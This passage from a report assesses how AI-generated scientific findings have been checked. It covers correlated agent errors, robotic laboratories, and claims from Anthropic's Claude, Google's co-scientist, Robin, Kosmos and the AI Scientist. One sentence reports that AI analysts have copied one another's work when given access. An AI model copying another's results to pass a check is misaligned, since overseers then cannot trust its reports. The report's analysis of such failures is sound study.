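With independent errors it would be σ²/n. The correlated checks are therefore worth as much as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten checks with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent checks. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 when the correlation r is 0.5.

| Correlation | 2 checks count as | 10 checks count as | 100 checks count as | Most that any number can count as |
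|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula applies to averages of estimates, but correlated errors also make agreement between yes-or-no verdicts less informative. Claude Code wrongly passed irreproducible results 37 percent of the time when it had the paper. If two agents each had that error rate, both would pass an irreproducible result about 13 percent of the time if their mistakes were independent, and about 25 percent of the time if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5.

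Measurements suggest that language models' errors are substantially correlated. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

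*PaperBenchX* provides similar evidence. If its ten agents had failed independently, each at its own rate, all ten would have failed on about 38 of the 93 tasks, but they all failed on 71. The published counts imply an average correlation of at least about 0.3 between two agents' results, so the ten agents are equivalent to no more than about 2.7 independent ones. Some of this overlap is artificial, because a third agent took over any task that either of two others refused. Failing to reproduce a sound result is also a different mistake from approving a false one, which is the mistake a funder most needs to know about. Researchers could measure false approvals by giving several agents the same set of claims known to be false.

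Using a model from another company is the easiest way to reduce the correlation and is probably worth doing, but Kim's results suggest that it will help less as models improve. Hiding the published result should do more to prevent copying. However, an agent may need the paper to understand the files. When the experimenters gave Codex the papers, the share on which it failed to produce an answer fell from 27 to 6 percent. It would be better to give the agent the methods and delete the results, much as Replica does with figures, and have a separate program compare the agent's results with the published ones afterwards. The organisers also need to keep agents out of one another's files, since AI analysts have copied each other's work when they could.

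Human reviewers don't automatically provide independent checks. If ten reviewers each ask the same model to read the code, their opinions may overlap nearly as much as ten runs of that model. A journal that wants a second opinion should therefore ask at least one person to read the code before consulting any AI.

None of these measures removes an error already in the data, such as the tablet fault in the invented drug trial. Avoiding that error would require scoring new patients on different equipment, which an agent cannot do by running code.

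## Robotic laboratories as replicators of physical experiments

A robotic laboratory carries out physical experiments from coded instructions, so it can collect new evidence that no agent can get by running code. The first "robot scientist", Adam, studied yeast genetics in the 2000s. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Adam stored competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Ding and colleagues call it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. However, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that people had engineered Adam's model of yeast, its measurements and its range of hypotheses in advance. Adam's successor, Eve, was a robot for early-stage drug discovery that researchers later used to replicate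 published claims.

### From a sentence to a plate of cells

*Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot* (Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues, 2022) used Eve to test claims from papers on breast cancer. One claim was that the cancer drug vorinostat lowers the activity of CCND1, a gene involved in cell division.

Software first looked for claims by searching the papers for a drug, a gene and a trigger word such as "inhibits". People then checked 43 of the claims against the papers and could not find four of them there. The software also couldn't reliably tell which cells the original team had used, because papers often name the cells far from the result.

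A paper may say only that the team treated cells with a drug, but a robot must be given every volume, temperature and waiting time. Because papers often leave these details out, Roper and colleagues next wrote a standard protocol rather than try to copy each original experiment. It gave every drug at the same concentration for 24 hours. This made the work practical but tested some claims poorly. For example, one paper reported that resveratrol, a plant compound, affects the gene TXNIP in opposite directions at different concentrations.

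Robots dispensed the drugs and cells into plates with 384 small wells, then washed the cells and broke them open a day later. People ordered the drugs and added the chemical probes for each gene by hand. An instrument then copied each gene's RNA repeatedly until there was enough to detect. Genes that needed fewer rounds of copying had been more active.

The analysis counted how often the gene's activity rose and fell. If it fell in all nine repeats of an experiment, the p-value would be 2/2⁹, or about 0.004. Two teams did this work months apart in the same laboratory, with slightly different protocols. Both teams used two breast cancer cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories keep growing indefinitely.

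### What Eve confirmed

The software extracted 35,925 claims from 12,260 papers. Roper and colleagues kept claims about genes known to matter in breast cancer, dropped compounds that were unsuitable or hard to buy, and chose cancer drugs and common dietary supplements from the rest. This left 74 claims, so the results do not describe cancer research in general.

| Result | Claims |
|---|---|
| Tested | 74 |
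| Significant change in either direction, for at least one team in one cell line | 43 |
| Published direction, in the cell line the original team used | 6 |
| Published direction, in the other cell line | 4 |
| Published direction, where the original team used neither cell line | 12 |

Roper and colleagues call the six claims "reproducible" and the other sixteen "robust", but all 22 are replications in the National Academies' sense. They make up 30 percent of the 74 claims. The vorinostat claim appears in two rows, so only 21 of the 22 are different.

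This standard was generous because each claim had up to four chances to pass, with two teams and two cell lines. If none of the drugs had any effect, luck could have produced a significant change for about 14 claims, about seven of them in the published direction. The actual numbers are well above that, but some of the 22 successes are probably due to luck.

The two teams' results also rarely matched, with both reporting a significant result for only two of the 43 claims in the published table. Vorinostat lowered the activity of CCND1 for both teams in both cell lines. The drug etoposide lowered the activity of the gene p53 in all four tests, although the published claim, from a paper that studied a variant of the gene, was that etoposide raised it. A blank in the table may mean that a team found nothing or that it didn't run the test, so the table doesn't show how often the teams disagreed.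 Even so, these findings give little reason to assume that the same robot in the same room will produce the same result twice.

A claim that failed to replicate may still be true. Cells from the same line change genetically as different laboratories grow them, so Eve's cells may have differed from the original ones. Eve also measured RNA, while some of the original teams had measured proteins, and RNA and protein levels don't always rise and fall together.

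### A-Lab and its critics

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, makes inorganic powders. Its robots mix and heat the ingredients, then measure the product with X-ray diffraction. The atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays into a pattern of peaks, and software compares this pattern with the one expected from the target compound. If the match is poor, the system changes the recipe and tries again. In November 2023 the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, and two more with human help.

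In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 compounds and concluded that none was new. A few were correctly identified but already known. About two-thirds, they argued, were probably known compounds whose atoms were less neatly arranged than A-Lab's software assumed.

Leeman and colleagues base their argument on the difference between ordered and disordered crystals. In an ordered crystal containing sodium and potassium, for example, each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one the two share the same positions at random. The A-Lab targets were ordered compounds, and the database they came from contained no disordered ones. But an ordered crystal and its disordered version can produce nearly the same X-ray pattern, especially if the two elements have similar numbers of electrons.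 A good match with the target's pattern therefore doesn't prove that the robot made the target. Leeman and colleagues say that a team should first try to explain the pattern with materials that chemists already know.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team report in a 2026 correction, *Author Correction*, that they reanalysed the X-ray diffraction patterns by hand and that reviewers checked this work. They stand by 36 of 40 reported successes and call the other four inconclusive from diffraction alone. They also removed a compound that was in the system's training data by mistake. They now explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The amended paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, claims 36 compounds from 57 targets. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials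 Discovery*, a recent review, still gives the original 41 of 58.

The critics largely won the argument about novelty, but whether the software identified the products correctly is still disputed. Leeman and colleagues think it misidentified the vast majority, while the A-Lab team thinks it got at least 36 right. Reanalysing the same X-ray patterns by hand is a robustness check, and it can't settle the dispute if a pattern fits both proposed structures. Somebody would have to examine the powders with another technique, such as neutron diffraction, which can sometimes distinguish elements that are hard to tell apart with X-rays.

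A second A-Lab with the same software and database would presumably give the same pattern the same label every time, repeating any mistake in interpretation. But Eve's results suggest that the physical part of an experiment can vary a good deal even when the robot doesn't change. When a laboratory publishes its raw measurements, other people can test the interpretation without repeating the experiment, as Leeman and colleagues did.

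### The yeast system

Language models can now do some of the work that people did for Eve's cancer tests. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes the yeast system from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. The system starts with about 60,000 recorded relations from public databases, such as which yeast strains tolerate which chemicals. Software searches these for patterns and links them to measurements of amino acids in thousands of strains that each lack one gene. This produced the 1,933 hypotheses. One was that yeast with less of the amino acid arginine would resist caffeine better.

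Agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote several plans for testing each selected hypothesis, chose the best and turned it into a file that laboratory software could use. If the file failed a check, the agent rewrote it, up to three times. Robots then grew the yeast for 20 hours and prepared it for chemical analysis. People reviewed each plan for safety, made the stock solutions, sometimes moved plates between machines, and copied files between computers that had no network connection.

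Brunnsåker and colleagues evaluated nine hypotheses, eight with new experiments and one with data they already had. In three cases the nutrient changed the yeast's resistance in the predicted direction, and a comparison with another amino acid suggested that the effect was specific:

| Nutrient added | Effect on resistance | Did the nutrient build up inside the cells, as predicted? |
|---|---|---|
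| Arginine | Lower resistance to caffeine | Yes |
| Glutamate | Lower resistance to spermine | Unclear |
| Aminoadipate | Higher resistance to formic acid | No, it fell |

Only the arginine hypothesis therefore passed both parts of its test, although the comparison amino acid also made caffeine more harmful, to a lesser degree than arginine did. In another experiment, the amino acid lysine protected yeast from the stress of a strong sugar solution, the opposite of the prediction. That result doesn't confirm the hypothesis, though it may be a useful discovery.

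The system generated the aminoadipate hypothesis as a follow-up, using data from an earlier experiment. The other eight hypotheses came from the original 1,933, and the system mostly picked the highest-weighted one for each amino acid, so their results are a poor guide to the remaining 1,925. Each condition had about ten repeats, but all the repeats for a hypothesis were on the same plate, so a wrongly mixed stock solution could affect them all. The findings therefore still need replication in another laboratory. Brunnsåker and colleagues have made this easier by releasing the code and data and recording failures as well as successes.

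### Sending an experiment to a cloud laboratory

A cloud laboratory runs experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. Roper and colleagues mention two companies, Strateos and Emerald Cloud Lab, and argue that such laboratories would let scientists share protocols the way they share computer code. Another team could then run the original protocol without guessing at missing details.

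Cloud laboratories could also serve as replicators that have no stake in the result. *Indicators for the use of robotic labs in basic biomedical research* says that the cancer biology project hired contract companies because it considered them both skilled and independent. A cloud laboratory would be less independent when testing an AI developer's findings if that developer owned it or provided much of its income.

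AI developers have begun to use these services. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for Ginkgo's cloud laboratory and lowered the cost of making a protein by 40 percent. This was a search for a better recipe, not a replication. The best of 36,000 results is usually partly due to luck, so the recipe behind it needs to be tested again, preferably in another laboratory.

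Remote control doesn't remove people from the laboratory either. RoboChem-Flex, for example, still needed a technician at the bench.

### Which experiments robots can repeat, and the cost

Robots are most useful for experiments with small, standard samples and quick measurements. A mobile robot chemist ran 688 experiments in eight days while improving a catalyst. Another system can make and test an estimated 216 thin-film devices, such as solar cells, in a working day. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes a third, Rainbow, which carried out 3,648 syntheses of tiny crystals.

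Robotic laboratories can't fully replicate many important claims. Robots can handle samples from mice, but people still care for the animals and do most of the procedures. A robot could test whether a drug lowers the level of a protein in cells, but only a trial in patients can show whether it slows the disease. Ecologists have to count fish in their habitat. If only one telescope or particle accelerator can make a measurement, automating it doesn't provide a second instrument to check the result.

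Even in cell biology, Eve tested only claims that a compound changes a gene's activity. A funder that relies on robots may replicate the experiments that are easiest to automate and leave the findings that affect patients untested.

Claims that suit a robotic laboratory could be very cheap to test. Roper and colleagues estimated that a more automated laboratory could test the rest of their 35,925 claims in five years for about $10 million, or $278 each. The cancer biology project spent about $53,000 per experiment, though its experiments were far more complicated than measuring one gene after one day.

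The $278 figure is a forecast that deserves some caution. The teams using Eve tested 74 claims in about 18 months, so the larger project would have to work about 145 times as fast. Roper and colleagues expected most of the money to go on technical support and supplies, which suggests they assumed most of the robots were already paid for. Even at ten times that cost, though, a funder could test about 19 such claims for the price of one experiment in the cancer project.

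### Two laboratories with the same robots

Suppose that a second laboratory buys the same robots, orders the same reagents and installs the same software. Whether it provides an independent check depends on what went wrong in the first laboratory:

| Problem | Would the same robot reveal it on a second run? | Would a second laboratory with the same set-up? | Would a laboratory using another method? |
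|---|---|---|---|
| Someone mixed a solution wrongly | Yes, with a fresh solution | Yes | Yes |
| One robot dispenses too little liquid | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| The supplier sold an impure batch | Only with a different batch | Only with a different batch | Only with a different batch |
| The protocol contains a wrong setting | No | No | Probably |
| The software misidentifies the product | No | No | Yes, if the method can distinguish the alternatives |
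| The first team invented its data | Not if the same team runs it | Yes | Yes |

The second laboratory is a good check on whether the first one carried out the experiment properly and reported it honestly, but a weak check on whether the measurement means what the first team thought. Adding more copies helps little because they can share the same error, just as ten AI agents with correlated errors may provide less evidence than three independent ones. Signed instrument records don't help either, because they would preserve the wrong identification.

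If a different method gives a different result, it is unclear at first whether the original laboratory made a mistake or the two methods measure different things. It therefore makes sense to repeat a surprising result elsewhere with the same protocol, and then test it with another method if it replicates. The main dispute about A-Lab's powders is over what their X-ray patterns mean, so a funder would probably learn more by sending samples to someone with a different instrument than by paying for a second A-Lab.

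## How AI-made findings have been checked so far

Developers of AI research systems have announced a series of scientific findings since 2025. Most have passed some kind of check, but usually one done by the developer or one of its collaborators.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase, because a long array of repeated DNA sequences sits beside the enzyme's gene. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude had "only high-level direction from our scientists".

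The scientists told Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases and gave it five examples. About 950 agents searched public databases for 21 hours. Scripps News reports that the agents picked about 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent, reading the raw DNA next to an odd-looking enzyme gene, noticed the repeats. It searched the literature for earlier descriptions of them and filed a report for the scientists, who did all the laboratory work.

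The repeats look like those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that researchers turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

The evidence is much better for some parts of the claim than for others. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described the enzyme and the stretch of DNA beside it in a giant virus called MarsHill. Claude's contribution was to recognise the repeats and connect them with the enzyme and a neighbouring gene. Anyone can check that the repeats exist by looking up the public sequence.

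Anthropic's team also ran two tests of whether cells copy the repeats into RNA, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. The team first reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment in which other researchers recorded the RNA that bacteria produced during an infection, and found many small RNAs from the repeats. It then put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and found small RNAs again. The second test replicates the first with new evidence, but only for the claim that cells copy the repeats into RNA.

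Nobody has shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses these RNAs or that the system edits genes. When Anthropic updated its page on 28 October, it still described the function as unknown. The finding had appeared only as a preprint, without peer review, and the team had not published the exact prompts.

### Does the Copenhagen group's finding confirm it?

A few days after Anthropic's announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he came across the enzymes in 2022 and identified the RNA repeats more than a year before the announcement. He had not published the work, but a bioengineer in California confirmed that many people in the field knew about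 it.

If two groups independently find the same thing, each has some reason to trust the other's result. But Mestre had used Claude for years and had shown it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the system. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) reports that he told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that Claude could also access his project's Google Drive and Slack messages. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists could not read them.

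Even a small chance of a leak greatly reduces the value of the agreement. Suppose a second group working alone has a 50 percent chance of reporting the same system if the finding is right, and a 1 percent chance if it is wrong. Agreement then multiplies the odds that the finding is right by 50. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the first group's result reached the second group's AI, which would then repeat it, right or wrong. The chance of agreement becomes 55 percent if the finding is right and about 11 percent if it is wrong, so agreement multiplies the odds by only 5. If the chance of a leak is 50 percent, agreement multiplies them by only 1.5.

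NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence of a leak, and Mestre doesn't claim to have any. He told CNN he thinks a more likely explanation is that Anthropic's scientists steered the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Information could also have become public through a patent application. A company that Mestre advised applied in 2023 for a patent covering the enzymes, and applications normally become public after 18 months, though this one might not have mentioned the repeats.

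In Anthropic's preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude finding the tandem repeats by reading the DNA, and that the model has internal signals that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence makes it plausible that Claude could have found the system unaided, but it can't show why the agents considered this reverse transcriptase promising.

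Even without a leak, the two groups' evidence overlaps. Mestre's group had analysed the same 2022 infection data, so its agreement about the RNA is closer to a robustness check than a replication. His group also did some of its work with Claude, so both groups may share any mistakes Claude tends to make.

Anthropic could do a lot to settle the dispute over independence by releasing the prompts and complete logs. It could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group found the repeats. Finding out what the system does would still require a laboratory to make the enzyme and test it. It wouldn't matter much whether that laboratory had heard of the earlier work, as long as it was prepared to report a failure.

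### Vaults from bacteria and viruses

Anthropic's next biology finding, announced in early November, has stronger physical evidence. It concerns vaults, which are hollow, barrel-shaped protein structures that occur by the thousand in animal cells. Biologists have known of them since 1986 but still don't know what they do. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that the team used Claude to search 15 billion protein sequences for relatives of the main vault protein. The team found candidates in 29 large groups of bacteria, in four groups of archaea (single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria) and in viruses that infect bacteria.

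Claude helped choose 44 genes, which the scientists put into *E. coli*. Fifteen produced protein that the team could purify, and seven of those proteins assembled into vault-like particles. According to Dir.bg's *Anthropic използва Claude, за да разкрие непозната структура на бактериален протеин*, electron microscopy confirmed the shape of four, two from bacteria and two from viruses. The team then worked out the full structure of one viral particle, which has 96 copies of the protein, compared with 78 in the human vault.

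To its credit, Anthropic reported how many candidates failed. It also reported two mistakes by Claude that people caught. Claude recommended an additive that interfered with getting DNA into the cells, which set the team back two weeks. Claude also skipped a standard step in processing the microscope data, which produced an inaccurate map of the structure.

Several different proteins formed similar particles, so the general claim does not depend on a single experiment. But *E. coli* made all of the proteins from synthetic genes. The experiments therefore show that these proteins can form vaults, but not whether the original bacteria and viruses build them in nature.

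Edward Marcotte, an evolutionary biochemist at the University of Texas, said earlier research had already pointed to such proteins and the real advance was showing that they assemble. Leonard Rome, who helped discover vaults, called the result very exciting, but he had joined the project as an adviser a month earlier. The work is also a preprint, and coverage up to 9 November mentions no other laboratory that has repeated it.

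Mestre has questioned this finding as well. According to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), he had been using Claude to develop software that models how similar proteins assemble into bacterial and viral vaults, and he found the coincidence suspicious. Anthropic denies that his work influenced its own. The dispute affects who deserves credit but has little bearing on whether the particles exist, because Anthropic's scientists photographed them.

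### The AI co-scientist and an answer already known

Google's AI co-scientist became known in February 2025 for matching an unpublished result by José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London. They study pieces of DNA that move between bacteria inside a protein shell. The shell needs a tail to get into a new cell, but the DNA doesn't carry the genes for one. Penadés wanted to know how the same pieces had reached so many species. His group had found that they use tails from different viruses, each of which can attach to different bacteria. The co-scientist ranked the same explanation first.

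Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it didn't. But the system's background material included a 2023 paper by his group, whose title already said that these pieces of DNA steal tails from viruses. The remaining step was to suggest that they steal tails from the viruses of several species. Penadés later said that everything the system needed had already been published, in separate pieces. The system still picked the right explanation, and he thought its other four suggestions also made sense.

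The evidence for the explanation comes from the group's own experiments, which it finished before asking the co-scientist the question and published in *Cell* in 2025. The co-scientist did no experiments, so the match between its answer and the group's explanation confirms nothing about bacteria, even if the system had never seen the group's work.

Gary Peltz's group at Stanford University ran its experiments after the system had made its suggestions, which is a more useful test. Peltz asked the co-scientist for drugs that might reduce scarring of the liver. It suggested three kinds, and he added two drugs of his own choice. In small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory, two of the system's three suggestions reduced scarring and neither of his did. This comparison is too small to show that the system chooses better than he does. Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at a British biotechnology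 company, objected that the drugs were already well known to reduce scarring. If so, the experiments partly replicated older findings, which is useful but gives less reason to credit the AI. Penadés and Peltz both co-wrote Google's paper on the system.

### Robin and a drug for eye disease

Robin is an AI system from FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation. In 2025 Ali Ghareeb and colleagues reported that it had found a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells at the back clears away debris from the light-sensing cells. Robin read the literature and proposed looking for drugs that make this layer clear away more.

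Robin suggested the drugs and the type of experiment, people tested the drugs on cultured cells, and Robin analysed the measurements. The best candidate in the first round was a compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin then proposed measuring gene activity and suggested more drugs. One of these, ripasudil, did better than the first compound. It also blocks ROCK, and Japanese doctors already prescribe it for glaucoma.

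Ghareeb and colleagues wrote that nobody had proposed ripasudil, a ROCK blocker, for dry macular degeneration before. But the idea was not entirely new, because researchers had tested a different ROCK blocker in an animal model of the "wet" form in 2015.

FutureHouse released Robin's code and the records of its agents' work. Robin ran several copies of its analysis agent on the same data and combined their answers, but this is only a partial check of robustness because copies of one agent are likely to share mistakes. A second ROCK blocker also worked, which supports the idea that blocking this enzyme makes the cells clear away more material. But the same team used the same kind of cells and the same measurement in both rounds, and it picked the best performers from a longer list, so luck probably exaggerated their effects.

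The 2025 paper reports no replication by an outside laboratory and no test of whether ripasudil protects patients' sight. Since the drug is already on the market, another laboratory could buy some and repeat the cell experiment fairly easily. A trial in patients would take years, because dry macular degeneration progresses slowly.

### Kosmos, statement by statement

For Kosmos, the data-analysis system that runs for twelve hours at a time, developers took a more systematic approach. Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues (2025) had outside scientists check 102 statements from its reports. The checkers tried to reproduce statements about data, looked up the sources for statements about the literature, and judged whether Kosmos's interpretations were right:

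| Type of statement | Accurate | Count implied by the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The overall figure of 79 percent is a poor guide to the accuracy of Kosmos's conclusions, because a conclusion is usually an interpretation. The sample included only 19 interpretations, so their true accuracy rate could be from about 36 to 77 percent. A conclusion can also depend on several statements. If it needs one statement of each of the three types, and their errors are unrelated, all three will be right only about 41 percent of the time.

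Mitchener and colleagues also presented seven discoveries by Kosmos. In three of them, Kosmos reached the same conclusion as human researchers whose papers it had not read during the run. One of these was that cooling changes how mouse brains process the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos worked from data that researchers had already collected, so this agreement is a robustness check rather than a replication.

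Mitchener and colleagues describe the other four discoveries as new contributions. One was that higher blood levels of the protein SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart. Kosmos inferred this from existing genetic data, and it needs to be tested in an experiment.

Edison Scientific, which sells Kosmos, warned at the launch that the system often pursues statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant results. The company said it often ran Kosmos several times on one question to explore different directions. This is a reasonable way to look for ideas, as long as anyone who publishes the best run reports the total number of runs.

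### Acceptance by reviewers

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is best known for getting a paper through peer review. Its developers sent three of its manuscripts to a workshop at a 2025 machine learning conference, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One manuscript scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, published in *Nature* in 2026, describes the system and this test.

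The AI Scientist did the research and the writing, but people chose the workshop and picked the three manuscripts from a larger number. The accepted manuscript reported that a method meant to help a neural network combine familiar parts in new ways didn't help. The workshop had asked for negative results like this one, and workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than main conferences do. Sakana said none of the three met its own standard for the main conference. It also found mistakes in the accepted one, such as crediting a well-known type of neural network to the wrong source.

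Workshop review doesn't establish whether the method fails to help, because reviewers judge the text and don't normally rerun the experiments. To find out, someone would have to train new networks with and without the method, preferably on other tasks. Sakana released the code and the experiments were small, so this would be among the easiest replications in the field to run.

Joeran Beel and colleagues tested the original AI Scientist in 2025 and found that five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. This outside check of the system's reliability didn't cover the accepted manuscript, which a later version had written.

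Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability*, assessed 28 public papers by five AI systems. They had DeepReviewer-14B, a language model trained to review papers, give each one a rating out of 10, where 6 counts as acceptable:

| System | Papers | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Zochi | 2 | 4.63 |
| CycleResearcher | 6 | 3.75 |
| AI Scientist | 10 | 3.35 |
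| HKUSD AI Researcher | 7 | 2.57 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 3 | 2.33 |

The model recommended accepting none of them. The three AI Scientist-v2 papers are presumably the three workshop submissions. If so, the system that had a paper accepted by human reviewers ranked last, and the model must have rated that paper at 5 or lower, although human reviewers had given it an average of 6.33. Zochi's developers had also reported an acceptance at a leading language-processing conference. So human and machine reviewers disagree about this kind of work, and neither had repeated the experiments.

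The review model found experimental weaknesses in all 28 papers and problems with reproducibility in 20. The first figure is less damning than it sounds, because a criticism of every paper doesn't help readers decide which results to trust. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have released only their systems' better papers, which would make the ratings too high. Some members of Zhu's team also helped develop both the review model and CycleResearcher, which came second. The team argues more broadly that AI systems were better at having ideas than at testing them, but the evidence came from agents from 2024 and early 2025, and agents have since become much better at running code.

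### Where each finding stands

The developers' papers and announcements for these findings do not report a replication by any laboratory without ties to the project, and neither does the press coverage of Anthropic's two findings up to 9 November 2026. A laboratory may have tried one of the experiments without publishing the result.

| Finding | Reproduced | Robust | Replicated by the same team | Replicated by others |
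|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART: cells copy the repeats into RNA | Not reported | Partly: Mestre's unpublished analysis of the same data agrees | Yes, in *E. coli* | No |
| ART: what the system does | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Vaults from bacterial and viral genes | Not reported | Not reported | Partly: seven proteins formed similar particles | No |
| Co-scientist: borrowed tails | The AI produced no data | The AI produced no data | The AI did no experiment | No; the Penadés group's own experiments came first |
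| Co-scientist: drugs for liver scarring | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Partly: older studies of similar drugs |
| Robin: ripasudil | Not reported | Partly: copies of one agent analysed the same data | Partly: two drugs of one type worked | No |
| Kosmos: statements and discoveries | 85.5% of the data statements checked | Three of seven discoveries match human analyses | Not reported | No |
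| The AI Scientist: accepted manuscript | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | No |
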